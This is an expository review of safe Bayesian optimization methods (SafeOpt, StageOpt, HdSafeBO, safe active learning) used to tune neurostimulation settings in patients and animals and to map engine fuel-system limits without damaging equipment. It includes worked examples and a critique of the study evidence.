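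Clinicians still mostly adjust the settings by hand, based on what patients tell them, as Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*. *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts* describes the usual procedure for Parkinson's disease. The clinician raises the current in small steps, notes when symptoms improve and when side effects begin, and looks for the contact with the widest gap between the two. This is dose escalation in one person, and it works because more current through the same contact is generally riskier. Electrode patterns can't be ranked by risk this way, because nobody knows in advance whether moving the negative pole by one contact will make stimulation safer or more painful. An algorithm that searches over patterns therefore has to assume that similar patterns have similar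 effects.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next test

The original SafeOpt algorithm, published by Sui and colleagues in 2015, uses a single function f for both benefit and safety. Testing a setting x is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. After each reading, a Gaussian process gives every setting a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on f(x). If a new reading would loosen either bound, SafeOpt keeps the old value. It then computes three sets of settings.

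The safe set contains every setting x′ that lies close enough to some setting x already in the set:

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the Lipschitz rule with a lower confidence bound in place of an exact reading.

The possible maximizers are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt can rule out the others as the best setting, because even their highest plausible value is below what another setting almost certainly achieves.

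The expanders are the safe settings whose next reading might enlarge the safe set. To find them, SafeOpt supposes that the true value at x is as high as the upper bound allows and checks whether this would certify at least one setting x′ that is still outside:

u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

SafeOpt then tests the setting with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x), among the possible maximizers and expanders. It skips the other safe settings, since more data about them would not improve the final choice or add new settings to the safe set.

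### Three tests on a small example

Suppose a patient can receive one of seven current levels. The score f rises with the benefit and falls below h = 0 when stimulation hurts. The true scores for levels 1 to 7 are 1.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5, so only level 7 is unsafe. The physician knows that level 1 is safe and that the score changes by at most L = 0.6 between adjacent levels.

The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of two levels. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the bounds lie two standard deviations from the prediction. To keep the example simple, every reading equals the true score.

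| Test | Level | Reading | Safe set afterwards | Possible maximizers | Expanders | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1–2 | 1, 2 | 2 | Level 2 (−0.08 to 1.83) |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1–4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | Level 4 (−0.19 to 2.21) |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1–5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Level 5 (−0.02 to 1.45) |

The first reading puts the score of level 1 between 0.79 and 1.19. Moving up one level can lower the score by at most 0.6, so level 2 must score at least 0.19 and is added to the safe set. Over two levels the score could fall by 1.2, so level 3 cannot be added yet.

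The second reading raises the lower bound of level 2 to 1.28, which is high enough to certify levels 3 and 4 as safe. It also eliminates level 1 as a possible maximizer, because level 1's upper bound of 1.19 is below 1.28. SafeOpt skips level 3 and tests level 4, where the estimate is most uncertain.

After the third test, SafeOpt moves to level 5 and measures 0.7. The lower bound there is 0.51, below the 0.6 needed to certify level 6. But the upper bound is 0.89, so level 5 remains an expander and SafeOpt will return to it. About four readings at level 5 would be enough to certify level 6. Level 7 cannot be certified, because even knowing level 6's exact score, 0.1, would not be enough.

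A simpler rule is to test whichever safe setting has the highest upper bound. After the third test, this rule would pick level 3 instead of level 5. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions, starting from 100 different safe settings on each. The simpler rule was just as safe but found worse settings on average, because it sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that could have led to better ones.

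Physicians rarely know L, so many applications drop the Lipschitz rule and rely on each setting's own lower confidence bound. This can make the search either more or less cautious. In the example, the lower bound of level 2 is −0.08 after the first test, and further readings of 1.0 at level 1 could not raise it above −0.06, however many were taken, so the search would never leave level 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

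Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions about f and the noise are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test meets the safety constraint and, after enough tests, the setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best one in the reachable set.

The proof relies on the intervals narrowing while the safe set stays the same. Once the intervals of all expanders are narrower than ε, either the next test enlarges the safe set or SafeOpt has already certified every setting it can reach with that accuracy. The same argument, applied to the possible maximizers, shows that the search eventually finds a nearly best setting. A physician can therefore stop when the widest interval in the two sets has shrunk to ε.

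The theorem gives a number of tests, t, that is certain to be enough:

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε²

Here |R| is the number of reachable settings, C depends on the noise, βₜ sets the width of the bounds and γₜ measures how much t tests can reveal. For 100 reachable settings, ε = 0.1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, δ = 5 percent and the theorem's βₜ, the formula requires more than 100 billion tests, even if γₜ is only 1. This worst-case result proves that the search cannot stall forever, but a physician cannot use it to estimate how long the search will take. The narrower bounds that researchers use in practice also speed up the search.

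### From recorded rat data to a patient

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt for spinal stimulation on recorded data. Other experiments had measured the leg muscle activity of rats with spinal cord injuries during 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. When an algorithm picked a configuration, it received a response from the data, so no animal was at risk.

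In up to 300 simulated tests, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and rarely chose an unsafe configuration, while a standard algorithm without the safety constraint soon chose one. But the researchers had fitted the Gaussian process to the same kind of recordings they used for the test. The model therefore already included information about how quickly the response changes between configurations, which a physician would not have for a new patient. The safety measure was also indirect, because a configuration counted as safe if it activated the muscles strongly enough, even if it would also have caused pain.

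With a patient, it makes more sense to measure comfort and benefit separately. But SafeOpt compares interval widths across settings, and a width of 2 on a comfort scale cannot be meaningfully compared with a width of 2 on a grip strength scale. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison by splitting the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then looks for the most useful setting inside that set with an ordinary optimization method. In the first stage, physicians could ask the patient about comfort alone.

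In simulations where the safety function varied only a tenth as much as the benefit, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. But with StageOpt, a patient may undergo many tests at the edge of the safe set before the search for a useful setting begins.

Sui and colleagues then used StageOpt with one tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain the ability to grip. Over 10 weeks, the patient completed 564 trials with a 32-channel electrode. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, learned from comparisons between them, and never tried an unsafe one. For each pattern, the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and currents. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that StageOpt had found the whole safe region. After about 400, its patterns clearly surpassed the physicians' best choice.

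The 564 trials without a violation were not independent, because the algorithm chose patterns similar to ones the patient had already tolerated. If they had been independent, they would exclude violation rates above about 0.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The narrow range of currents may also have prevented some violations that StageOpt would otherwise have caused.

### Allowing some unsafe tests

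SafeOpt and StageOpt become impractical when a setting has many parameters. They check a grid of candidate settings, and with more than about ten parameters, any grid small enough to compute is so sparse that neighbouring points are too far apart to infer the safety of one from measurements at another. When Wei, Yi and colleagues tried SafeOpt on a simulated problem with 1,000 inputs in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), it never got beyond its starting points.

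Their own algorithm, HdSafeBO, first compresses the problem. For spinal stimulation, it converts the electrode pattern and current into a 52 × 14-pixel map of the electric field. A neural network then reduces the map to 16 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between maps. HdSafeBO searches only in a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures, which include unsafe tests.

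HdSafeBO differs most from SafeOpt in its safety test. SafeOpt admits a setting if its lowest plausible value is safe, while HdSafeBO admits it if its highest plausible value is safe. In the example with seven current levels, the upper bound for level 7 after three tests is 1.95, so HdSafeBO's rule would admit the one level that hurts, and only the box might keep the search away from it.

Wei and colleagues proved that if a setting's upper bound, β standard deviations above the prediction, meets the safety threshold, the setting is safe with a probability of at least 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set β to 2 in all their experiments, which guarantees only a 2.3 percent probability of safety. Requiring a lower bound at the same distance to meet the threshold would guarantee 97.7 percent. The actual probability can be much higher than 2.3 percent, but the guarantee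 itself gives a patient almost no assurance of safety.

They also derived a limit on the expected total violation, the sum of how far each unsafe test falls below the threshold. Apart from slowly growing terms, the limit increases with the square root of the number of tests, so the average violation permitted per test shrinks as the search goes on. HdSafeBO therefore limits the total violation, whereas SafeOpt is designed to prevent any violation. One severe violation can add as much to the total as many slight ones, even though the two are very different for a patient.

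HdSafeBO was still safer than its competitors in the simulation with 1,000 inputs, with 81 percent of its tests safe, compared with 77 or 78 percent of theirs. The share of safe tests was much higher with a real patient, a paraplegic with a 16-contact array. Therapists began with 132 trials of settings they commonly used. Over the next month, the patient had 504 more trials. HdSafeBO recommended the settings for 441 of them, and the therapists chose the rest. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds while the patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair. The team recorded muscle activity and asked the patient and the therapists for safety scores.

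The aim was to activate one muscle group while disturbing the others as little as possible. Selectivity improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three of the recommended settings (0.7 percent) were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or injury. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of unsafe settings is about 1.8 percent.

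In the simulation, 19 percent of the tests were unsafe, so the algorithm's own rule probably cannot explain such a low rate. The researchers had limited the numbers of positive and negative contacts to combinations that made clinical sense, and the 132 initial trials gave the model useful data to start from. Wei and colleagues warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices in a completely unexplored problem.

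### What one patient can show

The two patient studies show that people with spinal cord injuries can go through hundreds of algorithm-chosen tests without reported injury, but they included too few patients to show how often the algorithms would harm others. The studies ran more than 1,000 trials on only two people. If one patient in ten had an unusually abrupt pain threshold, there would be an 81 percent chance that neither of these two did.

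The results also do not settle whether an algorithm finds better settings than a physician. Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's condition and response to stimulation stayed the same for 10 weeks, but rehabilitation aims to change both. If the patient's grip improved through practice, later patterns would score higher than earlier ones even if they were no better. Recovery could therefore partly explain why the scores crossed the physicians' line at around trial 400. Such changes could also undermine safety, because a reading from week 1 may no longer be valid in week 10.

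Researchers could account for gradual recovery without a control group. Because the effects of stimulation appear quickly, they could alternate the algorithm's setting with the physician's in random order on the same patient, without telling the patient which is which, so that recovery would benefit both settings equally. This comparison could show convincingly which setting works better for that person, but only similar results in more patients would show that the method is generally better. Wei and colleagues' patient was also sitting still, so the improved selectivity does not show that the patient could walk or move better.

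### Learning the limit in deep brain stimulation

The evidence for deep brain stimulation is somewhat broader. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* tested an automated programming system on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and Bayesian optimization chose the next setting. The best settings it found suppressed tremor about as well as those clinicians had already established, although a study of 15 patients could miss a moderate difference.

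The study also gives a rare estimate of how many extra settings must be tested to learn the safety limit. The search took 15.1 settings on average when a clinician specified the highest safe current in advance, and 17.7, or 17 percent more, when the algorithm had to find the limit itself. The spread was also much larger when the algorithm did so, at 4.9 settings compared with 0.7, so the search was probably a good deal longer for some patients. The 2026 review of artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation compares 15 to 18 tests with 25 for a full grid search. A grid of 25 points covers only a tiny part of the 10¹⁰ or more possible configurations, so this reduction applies to a search that someone has already narrowed down.

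*SAFE-OPT* (2024) introduced an algorithm that learns a separate safety limit for each subject, and tested it on rats. Stimulation through several electrodes impaired the rats' spatial memory at amplitudes that differed between animals. In an earlier thesis, *Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation*, Ghetiya had also found considerable variation between rats as the voltage applied to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, increased. The eventual aim of that work was to reduce seizures without damaging memory, so the researchers wanted the highest amplitude that left performance intact.

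The SAFE-OPT researchers used data from a first group of rats to build a simulation, which they used to choose the safest and most accurate version of the algorithm. They then tested this version on new rats, alongside conventional Bayesian optimization without a safety constraint. SAFE-OPT found a suitably high amplitude in about as many tests as the conventional method and never selected one above the animal's limit.

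This design is stronger than that of the spinal studies because the researchers fixed the algorithm before testing it on new animals and compared it with an unconstrained one. But they varied only amplitude. When there is only one parameter and higher values do more harm, a safe search can start low and increase it gradually, as in a drug trial. The results provide little evidence about searching among thousands of electrode patterns.

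### When the patient's response is mostly noise

Muscle activity and tremor are fairly easy to measure, but mood, memory and reaction time vary so much from moment to moment that they can hide the effect of stimulation. Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge cite a study in which deep brain stimulation shortened reaction times with d = 0.185. The effect was statistically significant, but it was almost impossible to tell from a single reaction time whether the current was on.

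If a researcher tests each of two settings n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. For a difference of d standard deviations to be twice its standard error, n must be 8/d², which is 22 tests per setting at d = 0.6, 89 at d = 0.3 and 800 at d = 0.1.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found 42 studies that reported enough data to calculate d for changes within the same person or animal. The average was 0.42, and about a third were below 0.2. Typical effects are probably smaller, because the review included only statistically significant results and used the largest one when a study measured the same outcome several times.

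The two researchers then simulated patients whose response depended on the amplitude and pulse width of the stimulation. Each search had 1,200 tests in eight sessions of 150. They gave the algorithms the true safety boundary from the start, so none of the failures came from having to learn it.

When effects were larger than 0.3, all five standard rules for choosing the next test found settings that achieved more than 80 percent of the greatest possible effect. At an effect of 0.2, the best rule reached 70 percent. At 0.1, the best rule reached only 22 percent, and three of the five did no better than random choice.

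The algorithms ran too many tests at the edges of the permitted range. A Gaussian process's predictions are more uncertain there than in the middle, because a setting at the edge has tested neighbours on only some sides. When noise hides the differences between settings, that uncertainty largely determines the next choice, and the search keeps returning to the edge. The problem gets worse with more parameters and with smoother responses. These tests are the least useful for a patient, because the current is close to zero at one edge and close to causing side effects at another.

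Tests near an unknown safety limit at least extend the safe set. The algorithms in this simulation were given the limit, so testing near it exposed the simulated patients to the most risk for very little information. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge did not test SafeOpt, but its rule of choosing the widest interval would probably also lead it to test near the edge, as its deliberate search for expanders already does.

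Noise also slows the expansion of the safe set. In the example with seven levels, one reading at level 1 was enough to certify level 2. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, SafeOpt would need 29 readings at level 1 to certify level 2, even if they averaged exactly 1.0. Near the true limit, where the margin is smaller, it would need many more readings, and each one would expose the patient to a setting close to the painful range.

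### Keeping the search away from the edges

To correct the oversampling, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge replaced the usual kernel with one that assumes no uncertainty at the edges. They also stretched the parameter space so that its outer edge matched the curved safety boundary. With an effect size of 0.1, the best rule reached 70 percent of the greatest possible effect instead of 22 percent. Early in the search, the best average over all effect sizes rose from 7 to 65 percent.

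The simulated patients suited this correction unusually well because Dastin-van Rijn and Widge had made the benefit fall to zero at both the safety boundary and zero current, so the best setting was never at either. For some treatments, the best setting may be very close to the boundary. The SAFE-OPT rats, for example, were supposed to receive the highest amplitude they could tolerate, and an algorithm that avoids the boundary could choose too low an amplitude. The correction also requires a known boundary, because an algorithm that still has to learn where the boundary is cannot stay away from it.

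The same laboratory later tried the method on living animals. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) looked for the amplitude that gave six rats the shortest reaction times in a task with changing rules. Each rat completed 775 trials over five days. The team modified the model so that it could also identify a best setting at the edge of the range.

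The researchers then compared each rat's personal setting with a standard 300 μA and with no stimulation, in mixed order over several sessions. The spinal studies lacked this kind of comparison. The personal settings shortened reaction times in all six rats, but by about as much as the best settings from earlier experiments. Optimization worked despite the noise, though it is unclear whether personal settings were worth the 775 trials. The researchers had fixed the range of currents in advance, so the experiment did not test whether an algorithm can learn a safety limit from such noisy responses.

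### Better measurements and better starting points

Recent work with patients suggests two ways to reduce the number of tests. The first is to measure the response more precisely. *StimVision*, a 2026 study of people with Parkinson's disease, used smartphone video to measure movement under different stimulation settings. It ranked the settings and identified the best one for every patient within one session. Halving the noise doubles the effect size, so comparing two settings takes a quarter as many tests. *StimVision* did not learn safety limits, but a safe algorithm could use its measurements.

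The second approach is to start closer to a good setting. Mikroulis, Lasica and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-specific and interpretable deep brain stimulation optimisation*, use brain scans to locate the electrode and simulate how much tissue each contact would activate. Their software then suggests contacts and currents, and can also use earlier clinical records. This requires no additional stimulation. However, a brain scan cannot show exactly when a patient will feel pain or have trouble speaking, so a clinician still has to test the suggested setting, starting with a low current.

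## Engines and fuel systems: measuring a machine without damaging it

Engine developers also have to find limits by testing, although their mistakes usually damage equipment instead of people. A physician looks for one good stimulation setting, but engine developers need a model that is accurate across the whole operating range, including close to the limit, because a car's engine has to respond properly at any speed and load the driver demands.

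In the fuel injection system that Zimmer and colleagues studied, engineers control an actuation signal and the engine's speed. Together these determine the pressure in the rail, the pipe that feeds the injectors, and this pressure sets how much fuel comes out. The fluid and the mechanical parts respond in a nonlinear way that is hard to derive from physics, so the engineers learn it from measurements. Some combinations of inputs push the pressure above 18 megapascals, about 180 times atmospheric pressure, which can damage the system. In other engine tests, the critical quantity is the exhaust temperature.

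The pressure also depends on how the inputs reached their present values, so a combination that is safe after a gradual change may be dangerous after a sudden one. The team's model therefore uses seven numbers: the current engine speed and the three before it, plus the actuation signal now, one step ago and three steps ago.

### Testing where the model is least certain

Safe active learning uses one Gaussian process for the quantity that engineers want to predict, f, and another for the safety quantity, g. Schreiter and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2015 for single settings. Among all settings with a high enough probability of being safe, it picks the one where the prediction of f is most uncertain:

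maximize σ_f(x) subject to P(g(x) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − α

Here σ_f(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction and α is the accepted risk for one test. SafeOpt ignores safe settings that can neither be the best nor enlarge the safe set, whereas safe active learning returns to any safe setting that the model still predicts poorly, however good or bad the result is likely to be.

Under this rule, tests tend to fall at the edge of the safe set. In the earlier example with a single reading at x = 0 and a length scale of 1, the standard deviation is 0.26 at x = 0.25 and 0.45 at the edge, x = 0.46. If f has the same kernel as g, the next test is therefore at the edge. This is hard to avoid with the fuel system because the engineers calculate the safety value from the same pressure they are trying to learn.

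### From single settings to whole trajectories

Zimmer and colleagues extended the method to trajectories, since a real system passes through many states on its way to a new setting. They used ramps, in which the inputs move in a straight line from their current values to a new end point in five equal steps. Each ramp starts where the previous one ended, so the algorithm chooses only the end point. If the engine speed is 2,000 revolutions per minute and the end point is 3,000, the system passes through 2,200, 2,400, 2,600 and 2,800.

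A ramp may run only if the model gives a high enough probability that all five safety values are acceptable:

P(z₁ ≥ 0, …, z₅ ≥ 0) > 1 − α

Checking each point separately would not be enough. If each of the five points has a 99 percent probability of being safe, the probability for the whole ramp is 95 percent when the points are independent and 99 percent when they are always safe or unsafe together. The true figure usually lies between these two, and the Gaussian process estimates how closely the points are linked.

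The algorithm picks the most informative of the ramps that pass. It measures information by the determinant of the covariance matrix, a table showing the model's uncertainty at each point and how the uncertainties at different points are related. For two points with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ². It equals 1 if the points are uncorrelated, but only 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, because the second measurement would then mostly repeat the first. Adding up the variances would give 2 in both cases, so it would not account for this overlap.

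Zimmer and colleagues proved that the average determinant eventually shrinks towards zero at a rate of (log n)^(d+1)/n for n trajectories and d model inputs. They later corrected the theorem to cover only trajectories with the same starting points as those the algorithm chose. With the fuel model's seven inputs, the expression grows until n reaches about 3,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a model's accuracy after a few hundred ramps.

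### The fuel system experiment

An expert picked a safe operating point, and the team recorded 25 ramps around it as the seed set. The algorithm then planned another 250 ramps, which gave 1,250 measurement points. The team compared it five times with a method that drew ramps at random and ran the first one to pass the same safety check. The algorithm reduced the model error and mapped the safe region faster. Because both methods used the same check, this result shows the benefit of choosing informative ramps but not how much the check itself helped.

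The check was lenient. In this comparison α was at least 0.5, so a ramp could run even if its predicted probability of staying below the limit was only slightly above 50 percent. Dividing a total risk of 5 percent equally among 250 ramps would have required α = 0.0002. The team made the search more cautious by giving the safety model a clearly unsafe prior mean, so it predicted that regions without data were unsafe. With an ordinary prior mean of zero, such a large α could have allowed ramps in those regions.

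As a second safeguard, the system stopped the ramp when the pressure exceeded its maximum, and the team recorded the ramp as unsafe. If the cut-off works quickly enough, a violation interrupts the run without breaking the pump, which makes a large α easier to justify.

Zimmer and colleagues ran their method without its safety check on a simulated system with two inputs. They also ran an older method of experimental design on it that ignores safety. With both methods, more than 40 percent of the trajectories were unsafe on average, which gives an idea of how many violations a safety check can prevent.

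### Finishing the safety check before the next measurement

No exact formula gives the probability that a whole ramp is safe. The usual approach, Monte Carlo sampling, draws many random curves from the Gaussian process along the ramp and counts how many cross the limit. This is slow when the accepted risk is small, because crossings are rare. Estimating a risk of 10 percent with a standard error one tenth that size takes about 900 curves. Estimating a risk of 0.1 percent with the same relative precision takes about 100,000. The computer must repeat the calculation for each ramp it considers, while costly equipment and staff stand idle.

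Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, reduced this work in two ways, one of which was to stop sampling early. Their program draws 100 curves and keeps doubling the number until the risk is clearly above or below α, so obviously safe or dangerous ramps need few curves. If the program reaches the maximum number of curves without a clear answer, it rejects the ramp.

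The other way avoids counting rare crossings. Let Z be the safety value at a point on the ramp and μ its predicted value, which must be positive along the whole ramp. The relative shortfall X = (μ − Z)/μ is 0 when the prediction is exactly right and 1 when the safety value has dropped to the limit. Each random curve has a largest shortfall somewhere along the ramp. Let m be the median of these largest shortfalls, and s the highest standard deviation of X at any point. A theorem called the Borell-TIS inequality then gives, for m up to 1,

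P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m = 0.2 and s = 0.25, the risk is at most 0.07 percent. A few hundred curves are enough to estimate a median fairly well, but at that level of risk they would probably include no crossing at all. The bound can overstate the risk, so in the version that Tebbe and colleagues prefer, the program uses it only to accept ramps and relies on counting to reject them.

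The methods were compared in simulated experiments on the fuel system, each with the same computing time and an accepted risk of 0.1 percent per ramp. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Safety check | Ramps completed | Model error | Safe and unsafe settings told apart correctly | Unsafe measurements | Unsafe measurements per 100 ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of curves | 12.5 | 11.7 | 50% | 1.2 | 10 |
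| Early stopping | 94.9 | 11.5 | 56% | 6.1 | 6 |
| Borell-TIS bound | 131.1 | 11.1 | 61% | 7.8 | 6 |
| Both combined | 134.3 | 10.9 | 62% | 10.8 | 8 |

The combined method completed almost 11 times as many ramps as the fixed one, though the model error fell by only 7 percent. Part of the speed-up is due to the fixed method being very slow. It drew about 3.3 million curves per check, a number the team chose to meet the strictest limit.

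The results in the last column cast doubt on the guarantee. An accepted risk of 0.1 percent means about one unsafe ramp in 1,000, but every method recorded at least six unsafe measurements per 100 ramps. Even if several of them came from the same ramp, the real risk was far above the limit. The shortcuts can't be the cause, because the slow method had the highest rate. Lowering the accepted risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent also helped surprisingly little, reducing the combined method's rate only from about 12.5 to 8 unsafe measurements per 100 ramps.

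The model is the more likely cause. The safety theorem of Zimmer and colleagues assumes that the first ramps provide enough data for the Gaussian process to estimate its uncertainty correctly, and here they probably did not. A faster calculation would produce the model's risk estimate sooner but would not correct it if it were too low.

### Replacing the calculation with a trained network

Even with these shortcuts, a computer has to update the model and search for the best ramp after every measurement. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) moved this work ahead of the experiment by training a neural network, which they call a policy, to propose the next setting directly from the readings so far and the number of tests left.

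The training used no engine data. A program generated pairs of random functions from Gaussian processes, one to be learned and one for safety, and shaped the safety functions so that the middle of the range was usually safe. The researchers then ran the network through simulated experiments of varying length and adjusted it to increase a score. Apart from a scaling factor, each test contributes

−log p(y) − log max(0.05, r)

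where p(y) is the probability density that the earlier readings gave to the result y, and r is the estimated risk that the test is unsafe. The first term rewards results that the earlier readings did not make predictable. The second rewards lower risk, but only down to 5 percent, so that caution does not crowd out exploration.

This score penalises the risk of a violation during training but does not forbid it. The second term is 3.0 for a risk of 5 percent or less and 0.7 for a risk of 50 percent. A test with a 50 percent risk therefore loses 2.3 points relative to a safe test, but the score still favours it if its first term is more than 2.3 points higher. Ordinary safe active learning would rule the test out no matter how much it might reveal.

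On the fuel system, the network needed less than 0.1 seconds per test, compared with about 8.4 seconds for a fast Gaussian process method. Over 100 tests, that is less than 10 seconds instead of about 14 minutes. Training the network took about 12 hours on a desktop computer, so it saves computing time overall only after about 50 such experiments. But developers can train it overnight, before they have a test bench running.

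More than 95 percent of the network's tests were safe on each of five problems. Its final models were about as accurate as those from ordinary Gaussian process methods on most of the problems, and slightly less accurate on the fuel system. These trials put no hardware at risk because they used mathematical functions, recorded data and a million simulated fuel-system trajectories. For the fuel system, the researchers matched the smoothness of the training functions to plausible values for that system, which a developer with an unfamiliar machine may not be able to do.

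Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no theoretical safety guarantee, only a good average record on problems that resemble the training functions. A 95 percent safety record allows five violations in 100 tests, and the network provides no measure of how risky any particular test is. They defend the method by noting that the guarantees of older methods depend on smoothness settings that engineers rarely know in advance. The high rates of unsafe measurements in Tebbe and colleagues' work support this point.

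Engineers could recover part of the guarantee by using a Gaussian process to check each setting the network proposes before the bench runs it. With about 100 readings and fixed smoothness settings, checking one proposal takes a small fraction of a second because it skips the slow steps of refitting the model and comparing many candidates. The check would still be only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

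### Why one machine's data cannot reveal a separate safe region

All of these methods begin near the seed set. An earlier paper, *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024), proved that an ordinary Gaussian process with data from one machine cannot certify settings as safe beyond a certain distance from its readings. A safe region on the far side of a wide unsafe gap therefore stays undiscovered.

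A reading's influence fades with distance. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean, usually 0, and the uncertainty returns to its original size. If the safety threshold is also 0, the model gives such a setting a 50 percent probability of being safe, however good the existing readings are. If the lower confidence bound lies two standard deviations below the prediction, a setting needs a 97.7 percent probability to be accepted as safe.

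The team also calculated how far the influence can reach. Suppose there are N readings with noise variance σ², scaled so that their typical size is 1, and the kernel value between the new setting and any tested one is at most κ. The prediction at the new setting then cannot exceed Nκ/σ², and its variance cannot fall below 1 − Nκ²/σ². For a threshold of 0, the probability of safety is therefore at most

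Φ( (Nκ/σ²) / √(1 − Nκ²/σ²) )

In the example, N is 10 and σ² is 0.01. At a distance of 0.56 from the nearest reading, κ is about 0.002. The prediction can be at most 2 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the probability cannot exceed about 97.7 percent. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, too far for the search to reach with these ten readings. More data from the first region would help very little, since by the same formula 100 readings would move the outer limit only to about 0.72. That limit is a loose upper bound, and in practice the search stops much sooner.

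Some methods for tuning robots can reach separate safe regions by using a backup controller that interrupts a test in time. Without such a controller, an expert has to supply safe starting points in every region.

It is unclear how often real engines have separate safe regions. On one of the engine data sets that Li and colleagues used, an ordinary search eventually covered the whole safe area, which suggests no wide gap divided it. The problem may matter more for machines with several distinct operating modes.

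### Using data from an earlier machine

Developers seldom start with a completely unfamiliar machine. They may have measurements from an earlier prototype, a related engine or a simulation. Li and colleagues use such data by modelling the old and new machines together. In the version they favour, the new machine's safety function is the old machine's function plus a difference:

g_new(x) = g_old(x) + d(x)

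Each part has its own Gaussian process. Data from the old machine show what to expect across the range, and tests on the new one gradually correct the estimate of how it differs.

Suppose engineers know precisely that the old machine had a safety value of 1.0 at some distant setting. If the modeled difference between the two machines has a standard deviation of 0.3, the lower bound for the new machine is 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The setting counts as safe, although nobody has tested the new machine near it. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2 and the setting stays off limits. The search can therefore move farther from tested settings when the expected difference is smaller.

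In simulations based on a standard test function with two safe regions, searches that used data from an old machine always explored both regions, while ordinary searches never left the first. The researchers kept only problems in which the new machine's safe regions overlapped with the old machine's. This selection made the old data helpful, so the simulations do not show what happens when such data are misleading.

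Entering a separate safe region may also be harder on a real fuel system than in these simulations, which let the search jump between settings. A ramp changes the inputs gradually, so it may have to cross the unsafe gap between regions. If no route goes around the gap, engineers would have to shut the system down and restart it on the other side.

Li and colleagues also used recordings from two related engines. The task was to learn the second engine's hydrocarbon emissions without exceeding a temperature limit. About 65 percent of that engine's recorded settings were within the limit. The methods that used old data had 500 readings from the first engine. Every method started with 20 readings from the second engine and chose 200 more.

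| Method | Safe tests | Unsafe tests out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No old data | 95.4% | 9 |
| Old data, difference model with its old-engine part fixed | 93.6% | 13 |
| Old data, difference model refitted as a whole | 94.7% | 11 |
| Old data, more flexible joint model | 91.0% | 18 |
| Meta-learned prior | 76.5% | 47 |

None of the methods reached the intended rate of about 97.7 percent. Using old data through the difference model let the search map the safe region in far fewer tests, and the final emissions model was about as accurate as without old data, but the individual tests were no safer.

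A meta-learned prior uses readings from earlier machines to choose the Gaussian process's starting assumptions, which then stay fixed. It does not add those readings to the model. This method, which Rothfuss and colleagues published in 2022, did only moderately better than picking recorded settings at random, which would have been safe about 65 percent of the time. However, the comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because meta-learning normally draws on many earlier machines to separate their common features from the peculiarities of each, and here it had only one.

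Old data also slow the calculation, because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Going from 220 readings to 720 makes the main step take about 35 times as long. In the engine test, the last refit took about 10 seconds without old data and 503 seconds with the whole difference model. The researchers cut this to 19 seconds by calculating the old engine's part once and keeping it fixed.

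### When the earlier machine is a poor guide

Old data are most dangerous when the new machine differs from the old one in a region where nobody has tested it. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model certifies the distant setting as safe because the old machine had a safety value of 1.0 there. If a weaker part lowers the new machine's value to −0.5, the first test in that region violates the constraint. A search that jumps to this setting skips the small steps of an ordinary search, during which falling safety values might have given a warning.

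Agreement between the machines near the seed set is weak evidence that they agree across the rest of the range. Two engines can behave alike at low load and differ at high load, where a change to the cooling or the fuel pump starts to matter. According to Li and colleagues, a model of the right form can fall back to an ordinary search if the two machines are unrelated. But this requires data from the new machine that show the difference, and the search can jump to a distant part of the range before those data are collected.

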